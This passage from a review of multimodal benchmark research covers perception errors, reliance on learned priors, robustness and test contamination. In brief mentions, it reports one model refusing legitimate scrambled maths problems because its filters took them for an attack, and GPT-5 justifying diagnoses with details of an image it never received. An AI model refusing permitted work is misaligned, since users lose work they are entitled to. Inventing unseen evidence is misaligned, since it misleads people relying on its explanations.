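In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a speech bubble in a comic contains the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. They probably guessed the word from context, since it fits a shouting bubble and four models are unlikely to arrive at the same real word by misreading letters at random. Like GPT-4o's misplaced corner, this mistake could easily pass for a perception error, and some of the 73% in Humanity's First Exam may be errors of this kind.

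### The same puzzles in abstract and natural images

If models reasoned in the same way about whatever they see, the style of a picture should matter little. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, tested this with 1,391 puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests, such as completing a sequence or finding the odd one out. Each of the five types comes in an abstract form, with geometric shapes, and a natural form, with everyday objects and scenes. These are the average scores for models of mid-2026:

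| | Abstract | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 78.2% |
| People | 90.3% | 97.7% |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do far better on puzzles with natural images than on abstract ones. Recall of test items would favor the abstract puzzles, because some of them come from public exam materials, while the researchers wrote the natural ones themselves. The result fits the idea that models handle familiar-looking input better. However, the two sets are matched only by puzzle type, and people also found the natural puzzles easier, by seven points, so part of the gap is due to difficulty.

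GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception to the pattern, mostly because of its results on puzzles about rotated figures. It solved 84.8% of the abstract ones but only 35.1% of the natural ones, while Claude Opus 5 solved about three quarters of both. A general account of how models treat familiar images doesn't predict this difference between two leading models.

The researchers also tried to separate errors in seeing from errors in reasoning. For 209 of the natural puzzles, they asked each model to describe the picture and then solve the puzzle, and used GPT-5.2 to compare the description with one that people had checked. When the description was correct, Claude Opus 5 still gave a wrong answer 8.9% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol (at medium effort) 11.9%. These appear to be errors in reasoning.

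The newer models did about as well when their description of the picture was wrong as when it was correct. The published percentages imply that, with a wrong description, Claude Opus 5 solved about 27 of 30 puzzles (roughly 90%) and GPT-5.6 Sol about 28 of 32 (roughly 88%). GPT-4o, the 2024 model, solved only about 2 of 16. The newer models' written descriptions are evidently a poor guide to what they used to find the answer. They may have reasoned about the picture before writing the description, or made mistakes only in details that didn't matter. A correct description therefore doesn't show that the model correctly perceived the details it needed, and the 9% to 12% is a weak estimate of how often reasoning fails.

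### Rewriting the text of a problem

In text, an experimenter can change the form of a problem completely and keep its content. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that preserve the answer. For example, it reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. For nearly all of the rewrites, the model got exact instructions for undoing the change.

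In the results from April 2026, average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to work on scrambled text, which the researchers suspect its safety filters mistook for an attack. Among the open models, accuracy fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. The researchers counted every answer that exceeded a length limit as a failure, so some of these losses may come from models using too many words to decode the text.

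Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. A simpler possible explanation for some of the worst results is that the models couldn't recover the problem from the altered text, much as a model with weak perception can't reason about an image it misreads. Mixing two problems letter by letter breaks up the usual tokens, and Qwen3 scored 0% on some of these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text zigzagged along rows but 65% when it zigzagged down columns, although the mathematics was the same.

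GPT-5.4's small losses do not rule out recall. Once a model has decoded the text, its reasoning chain contains the original problem. The answers to both competitions have long been public, so the model could recognise the problem and recall its answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the problems unchanged but put several unrelated ones into a single prompt and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt. So other material in the prompt can lower accuracy even when the question hasn't changed.

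### Irrelevant text and the order of evidence

Sometimes the added material has no visible effect on average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before ordinary text-only test questions. They ran each question 20 times with the added words and 20 times without them, mostly with reasoning switched off. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and GPT-5.4's fell by 2.1.

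Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, rising on some and falling on others. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, GPT-5.4's chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 26.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's by 10.0. These figures exclude the change expected from random variation. Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect, but a little reasoning before the answer removed much of it for GPT-5.4.

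Neither recall nor learned expectations predict this result. Made-up words contain no evidence and don't resemble a familiar question. The question itself stays intact, so a memorised answer should be as easy to retrieve as before. The stable average is therefore no evidence against memorisation. The changes were somewhat larger on questions the model had already answered inconsistently, but this inconsistency did not predict whether the nonsense would help or hurt. It looks as if a small change to the input can alter the answer when a model is close to undecided.

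On MMLU-Pro, the affected questions also differ from model to model, and the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. But in Humanity's First Exam, models tend to fail on the same prompts. These are probably separate phenomena, so one theory need not explain both.

Irrelevant text next to an image can push a model's answers in a consistent direction. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four open models yes-or-no questions about pictures and added an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. When they added the passage without an introduction, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers on one benchmark. When they introduced it as a caption "possibly related to the image", the model changed 42.0%. Its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points, so nearly all of the changes were from "yes" to "no". The four models date from 2023 to 2025, so the results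 are weak evidence about current systems.

To describe the effect, the researchers defined a margin, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". A positive margin means that the model answers "yes". Across questions, the margin with the extra text, m_c, was close to a linear function of the margin without it, m₀:

m_c ≈ a·m₀ + b

For LLaVA-1.5 on one benchmark about which objects are in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. The extra text roughly halved the model's preference and then shifted it towards "no". A "yes" turns into a "no" if the original margin m₀ was below 1.05/0.55 ≈ 1.9, where the new margin is zero. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a margin of 1.9 corresponds to a probability of about 87% for "yes", so even fairly confident answers can flip. Wang and colleagues confirmed that flips are most common where the original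 margin is small.

The order of the material also affects models' answers. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 multimodal models the same material in six orders. They rearranged answer options, passages, retrieved documents, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. They counted a question as flipped if the six results were not all the same. In May 2026, the flip rate averaged 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 62% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model. For sets of images alone, the three leading models flipped on 10% to 15% of the questions.

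The measure is strict because one deviating answer in six is enough for a question to count. A model that deviated from its usual answer on 2.4% of calls, spread evenly over all questions, would also reach 13.4%. The edits must also leave the correct answer unchanged. In one set of image questions, the researchers had to exclude 52 of 70 items because the wording referred to an image's position, so reordering the images could change the correct answer.

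A model that worked only from the content of the evidence, or one that remembered the content of the right option, would give the same answer in any order. The flips count against both accounts in their pure form, unless they are just chance. Paruchuri and colleagues tested for chance by repeating the same order six times, and found that reordering caused substantially more flips than repetition did. But they ran this test only on two Gemini models, at temperature 0. For the Claude and GPT models, which don't allow that setting, an unknown part of the flip rate is ordinary run-to-run variation.

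## When learned expectations override the image

The error categories in Humanity's First Exam can't distinguish miscounts from errors caused by learned expectations. To tell them apart, other researchers have built pictures where a learned expectation would lead to one particular wrong answer, and they count how often models give that answer.

### The counterfactual-image method

A counterfactual image shows a familiar subject with one detail altered, such as a puma with five legs. Before using it, the researcher checks that the model recognises a puma in an ordinary picture and knows that pumas have four legs. The researcher then shows the altered image and asks, "How many legs does this animal have?" The question is neutral because mentioning the usual number of legs could by itself mislead the model.

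For each of N questions, let aᵢ be the model's answer, vᵢ the answer visible in the picture, and fᵢ the familiar answer. Then

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ [aᵢ = vᵢ]

bias rate = (1/N) Σᵢ [aᵢ = fᵢ]

where the brackets again count matches. The bias rate is a share of all answers, including the correct ones. A model with 40% accuracy and a bias rate of 45% gives the familiar answer in 45 of its 60 errors per hundred questions, or 75% of them.

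Random miscounts would spread over several numbers, so a high bias rate suggests that the model is answering from expectation. But many altered pictures differ from the familiar version by exactly one leg or stripe, so a model that often misses one item will also give the familiar answer.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

The best-known study of this kind is *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, VLMBias, has 1,392 test images in seven groups, with each picture at three sizes. Image generators made the animals and logos, and programs drew the rest. People reviewed the generated images and rejected unclear ones. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini.

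All five models correctly answered every question about 66 unmodified pictures. On the modified test images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact rather than what the image showed.

| Subject | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| National flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
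| Chess pieces at the start of a game | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The optical illusions distort the averages because their yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer and half of the illusions are unmodified. Without the illusions, average accuracy is 11.4% and the bias rate is 80.1%.

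Chance explains few of these errors. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on the whole benchmark, the models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time. At least one of the five answers was right on only 27% of the questions. Tripling the image resolution also made little difference, raising average accuracy by less than three percentage points.

People can also see the altered details. In a small online study, people who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. With only a fifth of a second, their accuracy fell to 50%, and they gave the familiar answer more often. So people also fall back on expectation when they see an image too briefly.

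Two changes to the pictures suggest that familiar surroundings trigger the familiar answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and lowered the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. Printing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by 4.49 points from the original 17.05%.

Asking the models to be careful helped much less. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image added 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.70.

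### Are the models just bad at counting?

Vo and colleagues' results show that memorised knowledge only partly explains the models' failures, although they conclude that the models rely on it instead of the image.

The patterned grids are the clearest complication. The team invented them for the study, so no model could have memorised them. Each cell contains circles or tally marks, and their number increases from the edge of the grid to the centre, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. When models miscounted the marks in that cell, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. This expectation came from the picture itself, though it may also rest on a general habit, learned in training, of expecting patterns to continue. The other 44% of the wrong answers didn't fit the pattern, so many of them were probably simple miscounts or counts of the wrong cell.

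Removing the background supports the same conclusion. The bias rate fell by 41 points, but accuracy rose by only 21. About half of the lost familiar answers became other wrong answers, whose share rose from about 7% to 27%. With less familiar context to rely on, the models still got most of the counts wrong. Removing the background can also make the relevant detail easier to see, so not all of the 21-point gain came from weakening an expectation.

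A high bias rate alone is weak evidence that a model's expectations overrode the image, as the game boards show. A Go board normally has 19 lines in each direction, and counting 18 or 20 of them is hard for a model. If a model can't count them reliably, 19 is a sensible guess. That answer counts toward the bias rate whether the model saw the change and ignored it or couldn't count the lines and guessed.

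Poor counting is a less convincing explanation for the errors on animals. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 84.72% on chess pieces but 4.76% on animal legs, even though a chessboard has up to 32 pieces and no animal in the test has more than five legs. The comparison is imperfect because legs, unlike drawn chess pieces, overlap in photographs, but they are clear enough for some much weaker models to count. Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by marking each object's position, scored 74.36% on the animals. Molmo-72B scored 90.11% on them when it pointed at each leg before answering. But Moondream scored 0% on the grids, so this way of counting doesn't solve the problem in general.

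*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, deals with the problem by keeping most counts small. It contains 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. The majority answer from 25 human viewers per picture was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

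When the models answered incorrectly about altered pictures, they chose the familiar number 77% of the time. Each question had four options, so the familiar number would account for about a third of the errors if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The share was still about 77% when the models had to supply the number themselves.

*CounterCount* also gives strong evidence that models rely on a learned expectation rather than simply miscounting by one. Models tend to undercount, which would lead them to report four legs for a five-legged dog in VLMBias. If undercounting were the main cause, they should give the familiar answer mostly when a part has been added. Instead, they gave it in 64% to 67% of cases when a part was missing, and in only 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. Undercounting can't explain an answer of "four" for a three-legged dog.

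Counting ability still matters. Accuracy on the altered pictures was 69% when the true number was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more. It seems that the wrong answer comes from the learned expectation, and that a model relies on it more often when the count is hard.

### Newer models and stranger pictures

Scores on the original VLMBias images have not risen much in newer tests. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four of the seven groups (animals, logos, flags and game boards). Average accuracy was 11.6% and the bias rate was 76.7%. Ten of the 14 were fairly small open models, so the average is weak evidence of how the best systems perform.

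*CounterCount* includes more recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of the 16 models on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, but neither it nor Sonnet 5 is its developer's strongest model of 2026. Reasoning was off in the main test, and switching it on for four open models raised their scores by an average of 3.8 points.

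Alam also made the VLMBias pictures and questions less familiar without changing the correct count. Turning the pictures upside down raised average accuracy from 11.6% to 13.3%. Replacing the object's name in the question with the made-up unit "ITEM" raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 20.7%. The combination helped all 14 models and raised accuracy on animals from 3.6% to 22.2%.

An upside-down dog is no easier to see than an upright one, so better perception probably doesn't explain the gain. Familiarity with the picture and the question must have been causing some of the errors. The models still got almost four fifths of the answers wrong.

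The studies' findings on whether naming the subject in the question affects accuracy seem to conflict, but they are compatible, at least for animals. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot" with "animal" and found that accuracy hardly changed. They infer that models recognise the subject from the picture and don't need the word. Vo and colleagues added the names of subjects to their questions for two models and found that accuracy fell by an average of 4.75 points. But more than half of that loss came from chess pieces, and accuracy on animals was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall.

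In another experiment, Alam kept the picture the same and changed the rule. The models saw finished boards from four simple games, such as tic-tac-toe, and had to name the winner or loser. Three in a row wins under the standard rule but loses under the inverse rule, which the prompt spelled out. Average accuracy was 67.1% with the standard rules and 52.5% with the inverse rules, compared with 50% for guessing.

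The boards were identical, so weak perception can't explain the gap. Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless labels "KAP" and "POM", and the gap shrank from 14.6 points to 2.3. When the prompt explained that KAP was the favourable outcome, the gap grew back to 12.7 points. The models could evidently apply an unusual rule, but they did so less well when the wording was associated with the usual one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and did slightly better with the inverse rules. The gap also appeared when the models received the board as text, so this kind of failure isn't specific to images.

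### Closer views and side-by-side comparison

If a model misses an altered detail because it is small or easy to overlook, an enlarged view should help. Sun, Tu and colleagues tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) using PriVE-Bench, which contains 1,469 altered images of five kinds: objects with a missing part, objects with an unusual number of parts, changed fashion logos, changed everyday objects, and brain scans. In the scans, the researchers replaced the tumour region with the same region from a different type of MRI image, so its contrast no longer matched the surrounding tissue.

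GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the altered ones, where it gave the familiar answer 51.3% of the time and some other answer 2.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%, and the six open models scored between 27.5% and 40.3% on the altered images.

These figures probably overstate how often models would make such mistakes in ordinary use. The prompts stated the familiar fact before asking the question, and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. Many questions also had only two possible answers, so almost any error on them counted as following the expectation.

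The models sometimes struggled with the original images too. On unaltered brain scans, they averaged only 53.4%, so they failed the method's initial check. GPT-5 did better on altered everyday objects (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), which reliance on learned expectations would not explain. The counting results are easier to interpret. Average accuracy across all eight models fell from 83.1% on the original pictures to 17.0% on the altered ones, and 77.9% of the answers to altered pictures were the familiar number.

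Sun and colleagues then showed the models the same altered images either as a crop of the relevant region or as the full picture with an enlarged view of that region added in a zoom panel. Crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and zoom panels raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, so part of these two models' difficulty was probably seeing the detail. Both views lowered accuracy for five of the six open models, and the sixth gained half a point from the better one.

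Accuracy on the counting pictures fell by 3.1 points on average when zoom panels enlarged the relevant part. This could be because the model relies on a learned expectation, or because it can't count the parts at any size.

In another condition, the models received the original and altered images together, without being told which was which. This helped seven of the eight models. GPT-5 gained 7.8 points but still reached only 54.5%. Including the original made most models worse on objects with a missing part. Sun and colleagues suggest that the original image may have reinforced the models' learned expectation that the part should be there.

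### Examples in the prompt

A model that can't count legs won't learn to do so from a few examples in its prompt, because its parameters stay fixed. But if it can count and a learned expectation overrides that ability, examples might be enough to make it count the legs in the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) used this idea to distinguish a missing ability from an overridden one.

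The five tasks were counting animal legs, naming an animal's colour, identifying the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and describing where one object is relative to another. Each task had ordinary and altered pictures. The prompts contained up to 32 solved examples, balanced as evenly as possible across the answers and between ordinary and altered pictures, so a model couldn't do well just by copying the most common answer.

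Examples seem to teach the larger Qwen3-VL models more than what kind of answer the researchers want, since that alone should improve scores about equally on altered and ordinary pictures. With 16 examples, the largest model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Smaller versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered pictures.

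Accuracy on ordinary pictures was already near its maximum, so the difference between the two gains is weaker evidence than it looks. The size of the gain on altered pictures is better evidence. The examples may simply have warned the model that the familiar number could be wrong, but that warning doesn't supply the right number, so the model had to get much of that information from the picture.

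On counting questions, the largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. This would be expected if the examples made it count instead of relying on the usual number, because counting sometimes gives the wrong answer for an ordinary dog, where the usual number is always right.

The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which no familiar answer exists. The examples helped with some numbers of shapes and hurt with others. The examples could therefore bring out an ability the model already had, but they did not reliably improve a weak one.

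In an earlier test on the VLMBias animals, Vo and colleagues showed the models one normal and one five-legged animal, both labelled, before asking about a new one. Accuracy rose from 9.52% to 25.27% for GPT-4.1, but only from 0.18% to 1.84% for o4-mini, whose responses sometimes contradicted the labels.

The team then assured the models that the labels were verified and added a hint that the new animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 reached 60.81%, though some of its correct answers may be guesses, since five is the obvious alternative to four. The share of o4-mini's answers that matched the familiar number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only to 8.30%, so it had a second problem that the learned expectation had hidden.

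### Answers that don't need the image

In all these tests, the picture contradicts what the model has learned to expect. In an ordinary test the two usually agree, so a model can score well without using the picture. The simplest way to check whether a model is doing this is to remove the picture and ask the same questions.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash.

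| Model | NEJM with image | NEJM without | JAMA with image | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 86.59% | 82.91% |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 84.75% | 82.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 84.84% | 74.93% |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 80.50% | 78.40% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 69.90% | 68.90% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.16% | 25.30% | 38.20% | 32.60% |

On the NEJM questions, GPT-5 kept more than four fifths of its score without the image, so the test is a poor measure of how well a model reads medical images. The model didn't necessarily do anything wrong, because the description may give the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a doctor could often work out the diagnosis from those.

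The team therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that, according to clinicians, can't be answered without the image. Many consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.28% on these with the image and 37.71% without it, while guessing would score 20%. Without the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well as GPT-5. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the best response when the image is missing.

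Models can beat chance on such questions in at least three ways. They can favor diagnoses that are common, either in medicine or as correct answers in this sort of quiz. The set of options can also reveal the answer, for example if the question writer made the wrong options resemble the right one. And many of the questions are public online, so the models may have seen them in training and recalled the answers.

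Gu and colleagues replaced between one and four of the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily, from 37.7% with the original options to 20.0% with all four replaced. The correct answer was still listed, so a model that had simply memorised it for that question should still have picked it. This suggests that GPT-5 was using clues in the set of options. It doesn't rule out recall, because a model might recognise a question by its options, especially when the text is as uninformative as "What is the diagnosis?"

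With the image, the same change had the opposite effect, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Gu and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that models work by shallow elimination. But when all four wrong options were irrelevant, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the image and 90.9% with it, so nearly all its correct answers in that version of the test depended on the image. GPT-5 could use the image to reject unrelated diagnoses, but it had more trouble rejecting similar ones.

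When GPT-5 had to answer without the image, replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised its accuracy by about five points. The models seem to have treated "Unknown" as one more option to rule out, although it was the most reasonable answer when the image was missing. When the researchers asked for explanations, GPT-5 sometimes justified its answer with details of an image it had never received.

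Reordering the options had a small effect. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.71% to 32.00%, a difference of ten questions out of 175. With the image, it rose from 66.28% to 70.85%. Changes of this size could be largely due to chance.

The remaining test is closest to the counterfactual method. For 40 NEJM questions, the team kept the text but replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

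A model that ignored the image, or had memorised the answer to the question, would have kept giving the old diagnosis and scored close to zero. GPT-5 switched to the new diagnosis about half the time. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. The bias rate would help distinguish these explanations. If most of GPT-5's errors were the old diagnosis, the text or a remembered answer was probably overriding the new image. If the errors were spread over the other options, the new images were probably just harder.

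## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-5's training data included Gu and colleagues' medical questions. Even OpenAI would need to train a second GPT-5 in the same way, but without those questions, to measure their effect.

With a small open model, researchers can train one copy on the test questions, keep those questions out of another copy's training data, and compare the two.

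### Measuring the effect of a leak

Finding test material in the training data is easier than measuring its effect. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared public training sets for models that read microscope scans of tissue with the benchmarks for those models. It found that between 92.3% and 100% of the cases overlapped, with a consistent accuracy gap between leaked and clean slides. But the leaked and clean slides might differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show how much the leak changed the scores.

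*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by assigning the leak at random, as a drug trial assigns a treatment. The experiment uses 2,048 short programming tasks, each with a blank that any of four values could fill. A private list determines which value is correct, and the task contains no clues to it, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess and should score 25%.

Singh split the tasks into two halves and trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters that sit on top of an unchanged model. One adapter learned the answers for one half of the tasks, and the other adapter learned the answers for the other half. Every task f therefore has a score with exposure and a score without it, and the effect of the leak over N tasks is

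effect = (1/N) Σ_f (accuracy on f with exposure − accuracy on f without exposure)

Both scores are for the same task, so its difficulty cancels out. Both adapters also had the same amount of training, so any general effect of training cancels out too.

| Model and type of task | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect (points) | Effect on paraphrased tasks | Effect on restructured tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
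| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

Paraphrasing the tasks hardly reduced the effect. This is direct evidence for Liu and Zhang's warning that a paraphrase test can miss a leak.

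We can learn little about real benchmarks from the size of the effect. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, far more often than one would expect from an accidental leak, and Singh set the strength of the adapters by hand. The tasks also contain only text. Because reasoning can't solve them, the experiment doesn't show how much a leak adds when a model could have worked out the answer anyway.

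Larger models may gain more from leaked test data. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites earlier controlled experiments in which even limited contamination inflated scores, especially those of larger models. In Singh's results, the larger model gained more on database queries but less on Python.

### Training on the test and then changing the picture

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant experiment for multimodal models in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*. They deliberately trained two open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the questions, images and answers of two public benchmarks, MMStar and RealWorldQA. They trained each model for one, two or three passes through the test data. For some copies they trained an adapter, and for others they changed the model's main parameters.

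The team then altered the images so that a different option became correct. One question asks for the speed limit on a road, with 25, 35 and 45 as options. The sign in the original photograph shows 35, and in the altered one it shows 45. To make such images, the team

1. picked one of the wrong options at random as the new answer,
2. had GPT-4o write a detailed description of a picture in which that answer would be correct,
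3. gave the description and an outline of the original picture to an image generator, which kept the composition and changed the relevant detail, and
4. discarded every result that didn't have one clear answer.

This left 495 of MMStar's 1,500 questions and 440 of RealWorldQA's 765. These are some of the results on MMStar:

| Model | Training on the test | Original images | Altered images | Difference (points) |
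|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | none | 37.78% | 69.29% | +31.51 |
| | adapter, 1 pass | 52.53% | 44.24% | −8.29 |
| | adapter, 3 passes | 54.34% | 38.18% | −16.16 |
| | main parameters, 3 passes | 50.71% | 36.97% | −13.74 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none | 62.02% | 78.18% | +16.16 |
| | adapter, 1 pass | 78.38% | 71.31% | −7.07 |
| | adapter, 3 passes | 95.96% | 63.64% | −32.32 |
| | main parameters, 3 passes | 98.99% | 55.96% | −43.03 |

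The clean models did better on the altered images than on the originals, and every contaminated copy did worse. Comparing copies on the same altered images is the most informative test, because the difficulty is identical. Training LLaVA on the test for three passes with an adapter raised its score on the original images by 17 points but lowered its score on the altered ones by 31.

If the training had only added memorised answers, the score on altered images would have stayed near 69%. Either the contaminated copy kept giving the old answer when it recognised the question, or the training damaged its general ability. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring how often the copy gives the old answers could.

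The contaminated models still did more than recall memorized answers. The most contaminated copy of Qwen2-VL answered 99% of the original questions correctly and 56% of the altered ones.

### What the contamination study can't show

The altered images were easier than the originals, at least for clean models. In one original photograph, the traffic sign is so small that its text is barely legible, while in the altered version it is large and clear. Park and colleagues flag a model as contaminated if it does worse on the altered images than on the originals. Clean LLaVA scored 31 points higher on the altered MMStar images, so a leak could remove most of that advantage without the model being flagged. If the altered images had been harder than the originals, the rule would have flagged clean models.

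The team also used pairs of real photographs from an existing benchmark, NaturalBench, which show similar scenes but have different correct answers. The clean LLaVA scored about the same on both halves, 65.6% and 65.9%. After three passes of training that updated its main parameters on one half, it scored 98.6% on that half and 53.1% on the other. The contaminated model therefore does worse on altered pictures even when they are real and no easier than the originals, though it lost only 13 points on the pictures it hadn't seen, compared with 31 on MMStar.

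Another limit is that the leak happened in fine-tuning, where the test questions made up the whole training set. In pretraining, a leaked question would be a tiny part of a huge dataset. The team came closest to pretraining conditions when they mixed RealWorldQA into the 665,000 examples that teach LLaVA to follow instructions and trained for one pass.

The result was much weaker. The contaminated copy scored 51.82% on the original images, one question out of 440 below the clean copy, so the leak didn't inflate its score. On the altered images it scored 50.00%, compared with 56.36% for the clean copy. The rule flagged the contaminated copy because it solved eight fewer altered questions than original ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The study shows what severe memorisation looks like, but not how much a model memorises when a test leaks into a large training mixture.

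Park and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models that they had not contaminated. All four did better on the altered images than on the originals. The researchers assumed that these models were clean and took the result as support for their method. But the result is equally consistent with a small amount of test data having leaked into training, because the altered images were easier and could have masked the effect.

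### Other ways of detecting a leak

The team knew which copies were contaminated, so they could check how well other detection methods worked. None caught every contaminated copy on MMStar.

One method for detecting whether a model was trained on a test removes the images and looks for an unexpectedly high score. A LLaVA model that had not been trained on MMStar scored 19.4% on it without the images. Training an adapter on the test for three passes raised this score to 30.5%, as expected, but updating the main parameters for three passes lowered it to 8.7%. A model can evidently learn an answer that it can retrieve only when it is given the image.

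Another test rotates the answer options and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order. The clean Qwen2-VL lost 6.06 points, and so did a copy that had been trained twice on the benchmark and scored 98% on it. The copy had apparently learned which answer was correct regardless of its position, so rotating the options lowered its score no more than the clean model's.

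Gu and colleagues also replaced the wrong options in some of the medical questions with answers to unrelated questions. This makes the test easier, so a clean model should improve, and the usual rule is to flag any model that gets worse. Clean LLaVA gained 34 points and its contaminated copies gained between 1 and 21, so the rule flagged none of them. The method would work if testers could compare a model's gain with that of a clean copy, but nobody outside the company has a clean copy of a commercial model.

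Other tests use probabilities instead of accuracy. For example, they check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published version of a benchmark than to a shuffled one, or whether it can complete a question from its first part. In Park and colleagues' experiments, these signals didn't separate contaminated copies of a model from clean ones. Qwen2-VL's completion score on RealWorldQA was 38% before contamination and 10% to 50% afterwards, depending on the training method.

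These tests can also raise false alarms. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) used a test based on question order and found an apparent leak of PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue images. A non-medical baseline produced the same signal, so the signal came from the order in which the benchmark's makers had released the questions. On other benchmarks, they found problems that remained after such checks, including text contamination in a public copy of OmniMedVQA. They advise against relying on some common probability scores without an outside baseline.

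### What an overfitted model can still do

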